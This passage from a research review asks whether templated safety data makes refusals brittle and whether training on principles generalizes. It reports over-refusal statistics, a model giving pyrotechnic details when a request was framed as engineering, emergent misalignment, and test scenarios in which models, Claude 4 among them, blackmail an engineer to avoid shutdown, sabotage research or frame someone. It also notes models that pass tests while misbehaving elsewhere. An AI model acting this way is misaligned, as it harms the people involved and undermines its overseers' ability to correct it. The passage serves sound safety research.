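which is how strongly the trait is active. The gradient of this number takes the place of the query gradient in the influence function, and the inverse Hessian and the training gradient stay as they were. The score now estimates how a training example affects the trait, where before it estimated the effect on the probability of particular words.

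Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong math solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed the top or the bottom of the ranking, retrained on the rest, and had another model rate the answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Concept Influence gave better results than the ordinary influence function on all four datasets. With insecure code, training on the full dataset produced a rating of about 1, while training on a small subset selected by attribution produced about 10.

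They also grouped the training data by theme and ranked the themes by their influence on one reply, which was about violent revenge but mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws in passing. The top themes included legal terms, tax relief and food under the ordinary influence function, and historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime under Concept Influence. An auditor could get quite different accounts of the same reply depending on the method, even with the same model and data.

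Better results from filtering suggest that concept scores track the causes of this trait more closely, but they don't settle whether its origin is broad. The auditor chooses the direction "evil" in advance, so a list of thematically related texts partly reflects that choice. Texts built from one template could also rank high if they strongly activate the trait, so the auditor would still have to measure how varied the list is. Concept scores also didn't always beat ordinary ones. When Kowal and colleagues filtered a real dataset of conversations for safer fine-tuning, Concept Influence did slightly worse than the influence function at very small fractions of the data, though within the margin of error, and better above 10 percent. Plain probe-based attribution, which takes much less compute, did best there. On the wrong math solutions, however, it sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful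 examples.

Averaging over many replies is another way to avoid depending on one. The grammar results suggest that this can work, since the sentences Dai and colleagues found shared little more vocabulary with their queries than random sentences did. Five replies may be too few, though, because Kowal and colleagues saw little difference between using one and using five. Averaging over a wide set can also mix different behaviors. When Luo and colleagues traced OLMo 2 7B's refusals on a broad set of safety prompts and rewrote the influential training replies to be safer, the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. They think the breadth of the target set is the likely reason. A query that covers every kind of refusal can lead to data that teaches refusing in general, and such data may look broad even if the particular refusal an auditor cares about came from a template.

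### Copies that hide one another

Repetition creates a different problem, which no choice of query can fix. If the training data contains a thousand copies of an example, removing one leaves 999 that have the same effect, so each copy can score near zero even when the behavior depends entirely on the group.

A model with a single weight *w* shows how large the error can be. Each of *n* identical training examples asks for a weight of 1, while a penalty, of the kind used in ridge regression, pulls the weight toward 0. Training minimizes

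$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2$$

The slope is zero when *n*(*w* − 1) + *w* = 0, which gives *w* = *n*/(*n* + 1). Here the curvature is *n* + 1 and each copy's gradient has size 1/(*n* + 1), so the influence score of one copy is 1/(*n* + 1)².

| Copies | Fitted weight | Change if one copy is gone | Sum of all influence scores | Change if all copies are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
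| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.0091 | 0.083 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.99 |

With 100 copies, adding up the scores understates the group's effect by a factor of 101. The total shrinks as the number of copies grows, even though the behavior increasingly depends on them.

Now suppose the training data also contains one essay that supports the same refusal through a separate weight. Because there is only one copy of the essay, that weight is 0.50 and the essay's score is 0.25. This is about 2,500 times the score of each template copy and 25 times the score of all 100 together. Going by these scores, an auditor would name the essay as the main source and call the origin broad. But removing all 100 template copies would lower the refusal by 0.99, compared with 0.50 for removing the essay.

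This is an extreme case of a result by Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. For copies of a single example in a simple classifier, they prove that the summed scores can understate the effect of removal by a factor of up to 1 + σ/λ, apart from a small approximation error. Here σ is the largest curvature of the training loss and λ is the strength of the penalty. In the example, σ is 100 and λ is 1, which gives a factor of 101. The factor is largest when few other examples teach what the removed ones taught, as when a behavior comes from one template.

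Koh and colleagues removed groups of related examples from five real datasets, with each group making up 0.25 to 25 percent of the data, and retrained a simple classifier each time. The summed scores usually understated the effect of removing a group but ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The scores may therefore be good enough for an auditor who only wants to know which of several large groups matters most. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the ranking fails even though every group consists of copies, and they left open whether the scores rank groups as well for neural networks.

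Later work on neural networks gives reason for caution. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) built groups of very similar examples and compared the summed scores with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. The correlation was strong for some combinations and close to zero for others. Adding a term for each pair of examples in a group, which is positive when the two affect the measured quantity in similar ways, raised the correlation by as much as 0.67. The term corrects for curvature in the measured quantity, not for errors in the estimated parameter shift, so it would be zero in the example with 100 copies, where the measured quantity is the weight itself.

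Actually retraining the model, instead of using an influence function, doesn't remove the problem if examples are still removed one at a time. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of the records, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 came in groups of five near-copies whose answers differed by one token. They measured each record's influence by comparing the loss on it between models that had seen it and models that had not. Seeing a unique record lowered the loss on it by 1.41 on average, while seeing a record with near-copies lowered it by only 0.50, even though the models reproduced the answers with near-copies much more closely (an average BLEU score of 0.36 against 0.07).

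Meeus and colleagues also found a warning sign of near-copies. For a unique record, the most influential training example had on average 9.1 times the influence of the second most influential. For a record with near-copies, the ratio was 1.3. Many varied sources of similar influence would also produce a low ratio. An auditor who sees one can tell the two cases apart by measuring how varied the top examples are.

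Near-copies can also distort a ranking in the opposite direction. If a model has not yet learned their content, each one scores high, and they all rank near the top of the list. Heo and colleagues saw this when they chose 5 percent of a pool of 270,000 examples for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. Selecting by ordinary influence scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 66.9 for their method, which discounts examples similar to those already chosen. Repetition can therefore make an origin look more or less templated than it is, depending partly on how much the model had already learned from the copies when the auditor computed the scores.

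Several researchers respond by attributing results to groups of examples instead of single ones. *SCARV* (2026) pools scores across near-duplicates, which makes rankings more stable from one training run to the next. But pooling can't restore an effect that isn't captured by the individual scores, as the sum of 0.0098 shows. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) searches directly for the group whose removal changes a result most, but its efficient method applies to certain statistical models much simpler than a chatbot. For a language model, the practical approach is to group near-copies before ranking, then remove whole groups and retrain. The auditor still has to choose what counts as a copy. Grouping the 5,000 fixed refusals by reply means removing every example of refusal at once, while grouping them by request leaves thousands of groups, and removing any one of them may change nothing.

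## Does formulaic safety data produce brittle behavior?

If the argument from origin is right, a refusal learned from templates will fail in new situations. Researchers can test this directly by choosing the replies a model learns from, but their results are hard to compare because people use "brittle" for three kinds of failure. Suppose a chatbot has learned to decline requests for smears against a competitor. It may write the smear when someone asks in an unfamiliar way, which is a missed refusal. It may decline to write an honest comparison of two products, which is a false refusal. Or it may behave well until a company fine-tunes it on customer-service dialogues and then write smears for anyone, which is a lost refusal.

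Missed and false refusals are failures of carrying over, while lost refusals are failures of retention. A template could cause any of them without the others. (Training directly on cases like the test raises a separate problem, which "Does data about principles produce behavior that carries over?" covers.)

### How a model learns a fixed refusal

Chatbots' refusals are much more repetitive than their other replies. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two safety-trained chatbots 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions from the BeaverTails collection. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1 percent of replies to harmless instructions but more than 20 percent of replies to harmful ones. One model began half of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot provide information". Zhang and colleagues suspect that a refusal like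 this is an "outlier mode", a narrow pattern that the original model would rarely produce and that hardly depends on what the user asked.

To test whether a model learns a fixed refusal the same way it learns any other fixed sentence, researchers fine-tuned a model on harmful prompts paired with a fixed refusal, a fluent but unrelated fixed sentence, or natural replies written for each prompt. Within about 100 training steps, the model reproduced either fixed sentence almost perfectly, even on harmful prompts it had not seen. It never matched the natural replies as closely, but the measure was overlap with one reference reply, and a prompt has many good natural replies.

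The result on unseen prompts is evidence against the simplest version of the prediction, that a templated refusal works only on the requests it was trained with. One possible explanation is that the model could already tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and only had to learn to give the refusal to the harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading the base model's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts with about 99.7 percent accuracy. However, the two sets of prompts came from different datasets, so the classifier may have detected style or topic rather than harmfulness.

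They also compared the gradients that four kinds of reply to the same four harmful prompts produce in Llama-3-8B. They measured only the gradient for the output head, the last layer, which turns the model's computations into token probabilities. The gradient norm is the gradient's size. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated ones.

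| Reply | Loss | Gradient norm | Cosine similarity to the fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural reply | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

A fixed refusal produces a gradient on the output head about eight times as large as a natural reply does. The arbitrary sentence's gradient is close to the refusal's in size but much less similar in direction, so the two are alike mainly in how much the model has to change to produce them. The fixed explanation falls between the refusal and the natural reply, which suggests that adding reasons does not make a reply natural if every prompt gets the same reasons.

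The large gradient of a fixed refusal also helps explain why near-copies can rank high in attribution until the model has learned them.

### Missed refusals

Training on fixed refusals generalizes less well to a different set of harmful prompts than training on natural replies. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful BeaverTails prompts, answering the harmful ones with refusals from a fixed list. They tested it on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, and a judge model rated 42 percent of its replies harmful. Training on natural replies instead lowered the rate only to 35 percent, so most of this model's failures had little to do with templates. The difference was larger in Qwen2.5-7B, where the rate was 49 percent with fixed refusals and 29 percent with natural replies.

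Other researchers got much better results from formulaic refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones. They split the reply to each harmful prompt into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons for refusing. Llama-3.1-8B answered 3 percent of AdvBench requests after training on the stock refusals alone, and 2 percent after training on the reasons alone. Harmful prompts made up a fifth of this training data but a tenth of the other study's, and the two studies used different judges. Either might explain part of the difference in results.

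Training on stock refusals alone showed a weakness on four harder test sets, which include requests worded to disguise the harm. Mistral-7B answered 27 percent of these requests on average after training on stock refusals alone, 16 percent after training on refusals with reasons, and 15 percent after training on reasons alone. The pattern was similar but weaker in Llama and Gemma, and absent in Qwen. Where stock refusals did worse, the lack of reasons seems to be the cause, since adding reasons to the same formula worked nearly as well as training on reasons alone.

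The variety of the requests also matters. *TRIDENT* (2025) made safety data less varied by rewriting harmful requests in simpler words or by using self-BLEU to select similar ones. Models trained on the more varied requests were safer across several test sets. So in the hard case of 5,000 different requests and one fixed refusal, the variety should help the refusal generalize to new requests.

Models can also fail to refuse when a request hides its purpose. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report that the company's o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same details began "Tell me how". They then trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse or comply according to the user's intent and the other to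 be as helpful as possible without giving unsafe content. The second model was safer when the intent was unclear and about as safe when it was plainly malicious. This is good evidence that a refusal can depend too heavily on how a request sounds, but only indirect evidence about templates, because the researchers changed what training rewarded and did not separately vary how repetitive the refusals were.

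A low rate of unsafe replies can also be misleading, because a model that refuses nearly everything will pass any test made up only of harmful requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, using refusals the model had written itself. On three general tests of harmful requests, which were mostly not about politics, unsafe replies fell from 26 percent to 0.14 percent. But the model's refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous, rose from 2 percent to 74 percent.

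### False refusals

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state the case against templates most directly, in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*. They measured repetition in three widely used safety datasets by calculating the share of two-word sequences in the replies that were distinct. The shares were 4.8, 10.3 and 15.2 percent, compared with 20.5 percent for general instruction data. They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on mixtures with increasing proportions of safety data. False refusals on XSTest rose from 63 percent with no safety data to 84 percent with 40 percent safety data.

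Liu and colleagues varied the amount of safety data but not its repetitiveness, so their experiment does not show that repetition caused the rise. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports that adding safety examples brings diminishing safety gains and more false refusals, and it recommends small, carefully chosen sets. Liu and colleagues' model refused 63 percent of harmless prompts even without any safety data, so those refusals must have another cause.

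Kim and Kim come much closer to isolating the effect of repetition, because they kept the requests and the reasons the same and changed only how the replies began. In one version, every reply opened with "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusing. In another, they wrote the refusal in 15 different styles. The table shows how many harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts each model answered, across XSTest and a similar set combined.

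| Replies to harmful prompts in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal alone | 46% | 55% | 54% | 42% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reasons | 45% | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Refusal in 15 styles and reasons | 55% | 63% | 48% | 55% |
| Reasons alone | 65% | 76% | 68% | 71% |

Compared with reasons alone, the polite opening lowered the share of harmless prompts answered by 6 to 24 percentage points. Repetition can therefore cause false refusals even when the repeated words are harmless. Varying the refusals also helped, since after training on stock refusals with reasons, Llama had answered only 40 percent of the prompts and Mistral 52 percent. But varied refusals still did worse than no refusal sentence, and in Gemma and Qwen they did worse than the fixed polite opening. Repetition and refusing both seem to contribute to false refusals,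 by amounts that depend on the model.

When Kim and Kim increased the safety examples for Llama from 256 to 1,024, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 46 to 25 percent with stock refusals alone, but hardly changed with reasons alone, going from 65 to 67 percent. More safety data may therefore reduce answers to harmless prompts mainly when the replies are formulaic, which would fit the rise that Liu and colleagues observed.

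In a final experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to training replies whose prompts contained one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "drug". The other replies gave only reasons. The share of harmless questions containing "shoot" that Llama answered fell from 88 to 72 percent when "shoot" was the chosen word, and stayed between 88 and 90 percent when it was another. The effect was not always so specific. The share of questions about money that Llama answered fell from 60 to 36 percent when "money" was the chosen word, but also fell to 42 percent when it was any of the others. Each word had only 50 test questions, so a change of a few points means little.

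A model can also learn false refusals from the harmless parts of harmful requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts from a safety dataset, removing the harm and keeping the rest. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from the cabinet "legally and securely". A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6 percent of these cleaned prompts. After training on the harmful prompts and their refusals, it refused all of the cleaned ones. When training also included ordinary harmless instructions, it refused 71 percent of the cleaned prompts and 45 percent of loose paraphrases that dropped many of the original details. False refusals therefore became less common as the prompts moved away from the training data, but remained far more common than before training.

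Xue and colleagues greatly reduced false refusals without changing the refusals in the training data. They replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned prompts. Refusals of everyday chat requests fell from 57 to 21 percent, and refusals of school math problems fell from 96 to 1 percent. But the model also complied with more of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, 8.0 percent compared with 1.4 percent before. They detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they may have missed polite evasions on both sides of the comparison.

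López-Ávila and colleagues found a similar result with matched pairs of political prompts, one harmful and one harmless. Adding the harmless prompts to the training data lowered refusals of unseen harmless prompts from 33 to 4 percent, while refusals of the matching harmful prompts fell only from 92 to 88 percent. The unnecessary refusals come partly from a lack of harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, so an auditor who reads only the refusals ranked highest for a query could easily miss this cause.

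It may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference in false refusals. Their Llama model wrongly refused 9.2 percent of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts after training on fixed refusals and 9.6 percent after training on natural replies, a difference of one prompt. Their harmless training examples outnumbered the harmful ones nine to one and came from the same collection, so the model may have seen enough harmless prompts similar to the harmful ones to avoid extra false refusals, even when trained on fixed refusals.

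### Lost refusals

To measure retention, Zhang and colleagues took models that had learned different kinds of safety reply and trained them further on 10,000 harmless instructions. The safety replies were fixed refusals, an existing chatbot's ordinary replies (often formulaic too), or natural replies. They usually produced the natural replies by weakening a chatbot's tendency to refuse and then asking it to analyze why each request was harmful. The table shows the share of harmful replies on AdvBench before and after the further training. The last column is the share of safe replies afterward divided by the share before.

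| Model | Safety replies | Harmful before | Harmful after | Rise in points | Safe share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 | 50% |
| | Ordinary | 46.5% | 63.8% | 17.3 | 68% |
| | Natural | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 | 18% |
| | Ordinary | 18.3% | 73.2% | 54.9 | 33% |
| | Natural | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 | 35% |
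| | Ordinary | 37.7% | 68.7% | 31.0 | 50% |
| | Natural | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 | 61% |

Models trained on natural replies ended up safest in every case, but they did not always lose less safety than models trained on fixed ones. Qwen lost more points with natural replies, Mistral lost three fewer, which is within the variation between runs, and only Llama lost clearly fewer. Counting points favors a model that started out unsafe, because it has less safety to lose. All three models kept a larger share of their safe replies after training on natural replies than on fixed ones, though Qwen kept the largest share after training on ordinary chatbot replies.

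Natural replies also had an advantage for Llama when the later training was on math problems. Its refusal rate fell from 61 to 16 percent when it had first learned fixed sentences, and from 68 to 34 percent when it had first learned natural replies.

The benefit was smaller with preference training. One version of a Mistral chatbot was trained on an existing set of preference pairs, and another on pairs chosen to favor natural replies. Both gave almost no harmful replies at first. After further training on harmless data, 75 percent of replies were harmful in the first version and 71 percent in the second. This is a cleaner test of retention because both versions started out equally safe. However, the existing pairs contained ordinary safe replies rather than one fixed refusal, so the contrast between templated and natural data was weaker.

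Zhang and colleagues also tested which safe replies teach safety behavior that lasts through further training. For each prompt, they had the model write 50 candidates, kept the safe ones, and chose the preferred reply by its perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to the model. After further training, 66 percent of replies were harmful when the preferred replies had been the most surprising ones, compared with 59 percent when they had been the least surprising. Before that training, both rates were between 12 and 15 percent. Safety behavior therefore seems to last somewhat better when it is learned from replies closer to what the model would normally write.

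They caution that none of this separates the effects of length, grounding (how closely a reply addresses the particular request) and distributional support (how likely the original model would be to write it). The natural replies used for Llama averaged 117 words, while a fixed refusal is about a sentence long. A longer reply gives the model more to learn from, and that alone might help the safety behavior last.

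Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical reason why repetition itself could matter. They split the effect of further fine-tuning on safety into a pull from the new data and a "rebound" that depends on the model's current behavior. Let *s* be the probability that a reply will turn out safe. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that the next token is *i* given a safe reply, and *q<sub>i</sub>* the same given an unsafe one. In their simplest case, where training on a token changes only that token's score, the rebound is

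$$-\,s\sum_i p_i^2 \;+\; (1-s)\sum_i q_i^2$$

A negative value pushes the model toward unsafe replies. Each sum is 1 if all replies of that type begin with the same token, and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten first tokens. Suppose 90 percent of replies are safe and the unsafe ones are spread evenly over ten first tokens. If every safe reply begins with "Sorry", the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the safe replies are also spread evenly over ten, it is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, which is about eleven times weaker. On this account, varied openings protect refusals whether or not the replies address the particular request.

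Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of safety data and found behavior consistent with the prediction. They also found that models relearn lost safety behavior faster than they first learned it. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore retain traces of that behavior, which a test of its replies would miss.

### What an auditor could predict

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a correct label would help predict a model's behavior. Averaged over their three models, training on fixed refusals led to 13.5 percentage points more harmful replies than training on natural ones before further training, and 17.2 points more afterward. If only 70 percent of an auditor's labels were right, those gaps would shrink to about 5 and 7 points, even if every model still followed the rule its data had taught. For false refusals, the results of Kim and Kim imply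 a 25-point gap for Llama between stock refusals with reasons and reasons alone, which the same labeling errors would reduce to 10 points. Zhang and colleagues found practically no gap in false refusals.

If a model was trained on templated refusals, that is a reason to expect it to be less safe after later training than if it had been trained on natural ones. It is a weaker reason to expect the model to miss harmful requests, because templated refusals often generalize to new ones, especially when the training requests were varied. Whether to expect the model to refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the harmless data included alongside the templates. An auditor who calls a refusal brittle should say which of these failures they expect.

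## Does data about principles produce behavior that carries over?

A developer can train a model on explanations of why an action is wrong, advice to people facing hard choices, or essays about how an AI should behave, instead of on thousands of refusals. If the argument from origin is right, good conduct learned from such data will appear in situations unlike the training data. The weaknesses of templates don't establish this, because rules learned from broader data might carry over only a little further, or only to some kinds of situations.

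Anthropic has published the most detailed experiments, which grew out of a failure in its own models. In one fictional test scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer backed down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes attempts to train this behavior out. The experiments used three such tests, called honeypots, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average.

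### Training on cases like the test

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios built like the tests, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They used a judge model to filter the transcripts, keeping about 10,000 (30 million tokens) in which the assistant had not taken the unethical option. Fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent.

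Kutasov and colleagues then kept the same kind of scenario but had Claude write the replies with extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant declined the unethical option in both sets of transcripts, but it said much more about its reasons in the new set. In one of the original transcripts, an assistant that inspects fishing boats declines to sabotage a rival system after mainly discussing which system keeps boats safer. In one of the new ones, an assistant considers whether changing performance data would be falsification and looks for a proper channel for its complaint.

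The best version of these instructions reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and enlarging the dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent. Differences in the number of transcripts don't explain the advantage, because cutting each dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results.

A model that rarely misbehaves in the tests may still misbehave elsewhere. Training on test-like dilemmas did not improve results on Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for many other kinds of misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never committed blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it can remove the misbehavior that tests would catch without fixing most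 of the underlying problem.

An auditor who traced Sonnet 4.5's good conduct on the blackmail test to its training data would probably find near-copies of the test, call the origin templated, and predict problems in other situations. That prediction would have been right, but it would only weakly support the argument from origin because the two released models differed in many other ways.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

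The most successful dataset put the user in the dilemma. Each user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave advice. In one example, a power grid's security architect says human staff must approve any automated defense that might affect more than 10 percent of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay this causes, and the architect asks what the threshold should be. The assistant declines to pick a number, says the decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it.

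Nothing in this conversation threatens the assistant, and it has no tools to act with. Yet training on 3 million tokens of such advice lowered misbehavior on the honeypots to about 1 percent. Reaching the same rate with test-like dilemmas took 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of the audit. The behavior carried over from one kind of situation to a very different one, as we would expect from broad data if the argument from origin is right.

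The advice was more closely related to the tests than its form suggests. The researchers gave Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They asked it for relevant principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and act, and built the dilemmas from those principles. The dataset was therefore related to the tests by meaning and not by wording, which fits the definition of a broad origin. But the researchers had designed it to address a known fault. A developer can't do that for a fault nobody has noticed, and the audit is the only part of this evidence that bears on such faults.

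### Breadth or quality

To write the advice, Claude drafted a user's request, revised it to sound more natural, drafted a reply under instructions to follow the constitution, and rewrote the reply while shown the relevant part of the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues tested the steps by leaving them out. When Claude didn't revise the requests, the rate of misbehavior was 2 percent, which is within the margin of error of the full version's rate. The rate was 19 percent when Claude didn't rewrite the replies, close to the 22 percent of the model with no extra training.

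Arranging the results by situation and by reply makes the problem clear.

| Situation in the training data | Replies before improvement | Improved replies |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant faces a dilemma, as in the tests | 15% | 3%, or 1% with more data |
| The assistant advises a user who faces one | 19% | 1% |

On these three tests, improving the replies made a large difference in both rows, while changing how much the situations differed from the test made little difference in either column. The evidence that breadth helps depends on the audit, where advice did better than test-like dilemmas. The audit results don't include the advice data without rewriting, so they don't show whether breadth would help when the replies are mediocre.

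"Quality" is also a loose term for what the rewriting changed. The new replies may have given better reasons, followed the constitution more closely, or just been clearer and more specific. Researchers could test the last explanation by having a model rewrite the same replies for clarity alone, without seeing the constitution. If that also brought the rate down to 1 percent, the original result would be weak evidence that the principles mattered. The comparison between the two sets of test-like transcripts is better evidence that reasons matter, because the assistant took the right action in both. But the extra instructions could have changed more than the amount of reasoning.

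The tests are another reason for caution, because Anthropic wrote the constitution, the training data, the honeypots and the audit, and its researchers compared many datasets on the same three scores. The best of many datasets will usually score somewhat better on those tests than it would on new ones. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 19 and 1 percent, but the finding that 3 million tokens of advice did exactly as well as 85 million tokens of test-like data is less trustworthy. Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't fully explain why several of their methods work and that other companies may get different results.

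### Documents and stories about AI

Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without tools. The Anthropic researchers hypothesize that the original failure occurred because the model, in an unfamiliar setting, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI usually went in its pretraining data. Grosse and colleagues had reached a similar view of the assistant that refused shutdown. As a check, the Anthropic researchers changed the AI's name in one sabotage scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude than when it had a random name, which suggests that some of the effect of its safety training depended on the name.

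Because stories may have contributed to the blackmail, the researchers tested whether better stories could reduce it. They used synthetic document training, which uses model-written texts that resemble pretraining documents. Some of the texts discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts. Others were fiction about AIs that behave well, often in ordinary difficult conversations, with narration of what the AI was thinking. Neither the stories nor the constitution described the blackmail scenario. Training on both kinds of text reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

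The documents resemble the tests less than the advice did, since they don't show an assistant answering anyone. The improvement was also smaller and took about a hundred times as much text, although the two results aren't strictly comparable because they come from different starting models and tests. The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories matter. They wrote many of the stories to show good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but concede that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

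Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and committed less blackmail. This is some evidence that models don't just memorize the constitution without acting on it, but the models had read different amounts of text, and more reading could have improved all three scores separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, which suggests incomplete learning. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

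Model spec midtraining is another method that uses documents about a developer's principles. "Narrow data with wide effects, and the same data with different effects" covers it.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

The Anthropic experiments took models already trained on ordinary web text and trained them further on added documents. *Alignment Pretraining* instead trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the texts about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents showed AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in such situations for the other.

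They tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 scenarios from articles and similar sources about AI safety, and the researchers generated thousands of synthetic documents for each one. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any fine-tuning.

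| Texts about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behavior had as strong an effect on the textbook scenarios as on the scenarios they covered, so the model did not need a document closely matching each scenario. Adding these documents also helped much more than removing discussion of AI. The documents usually explained why the AI had rejected the other option. The researchers suggest that a model with no exposure to such choices may not have learned what is at stake in them.

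The documents about misbehavior came from the same process, but they raised the rate by 6 points on the scenarios they covered and not at all on the others. The original effect was small, so there was less to carry over. Still, the two collections were about equally broad and differed in what the AIs in them did, so breadth can't fully explain the difference in results.

Most of the benefit remained after all four models went through identical supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time on the scenarios with matching documents, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The timing of the documents made little difference. In a comparison of training stages, the final rate was 13 percent when the documents were present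 throughout and 15 percent when they appeared only in a short extra round at the end of base training, which used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers think that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to remove. An auditor who traced the finished model's conduct to those documents and judged them by their content would have wrongly predicted that they made the model more misaligned.

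These tests are also easy compared with the honeypots. The model picks one of two described options and never has to notice a dilemma. All the scenarios, including the held-out ones, have the same format and similar themes, such as deception and the pursuit of power. A model could do well by learning that AIs in this kind of text choose what a safety researcher would approve of, which might not help it in a long coding task where no one has described the options. Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers also did only one run per condition, so the error bars reflect variation between prompt wordings but not between runs.

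### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) took up the question of harder tests, using documents from the *Alignment Pretraining* collection and a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

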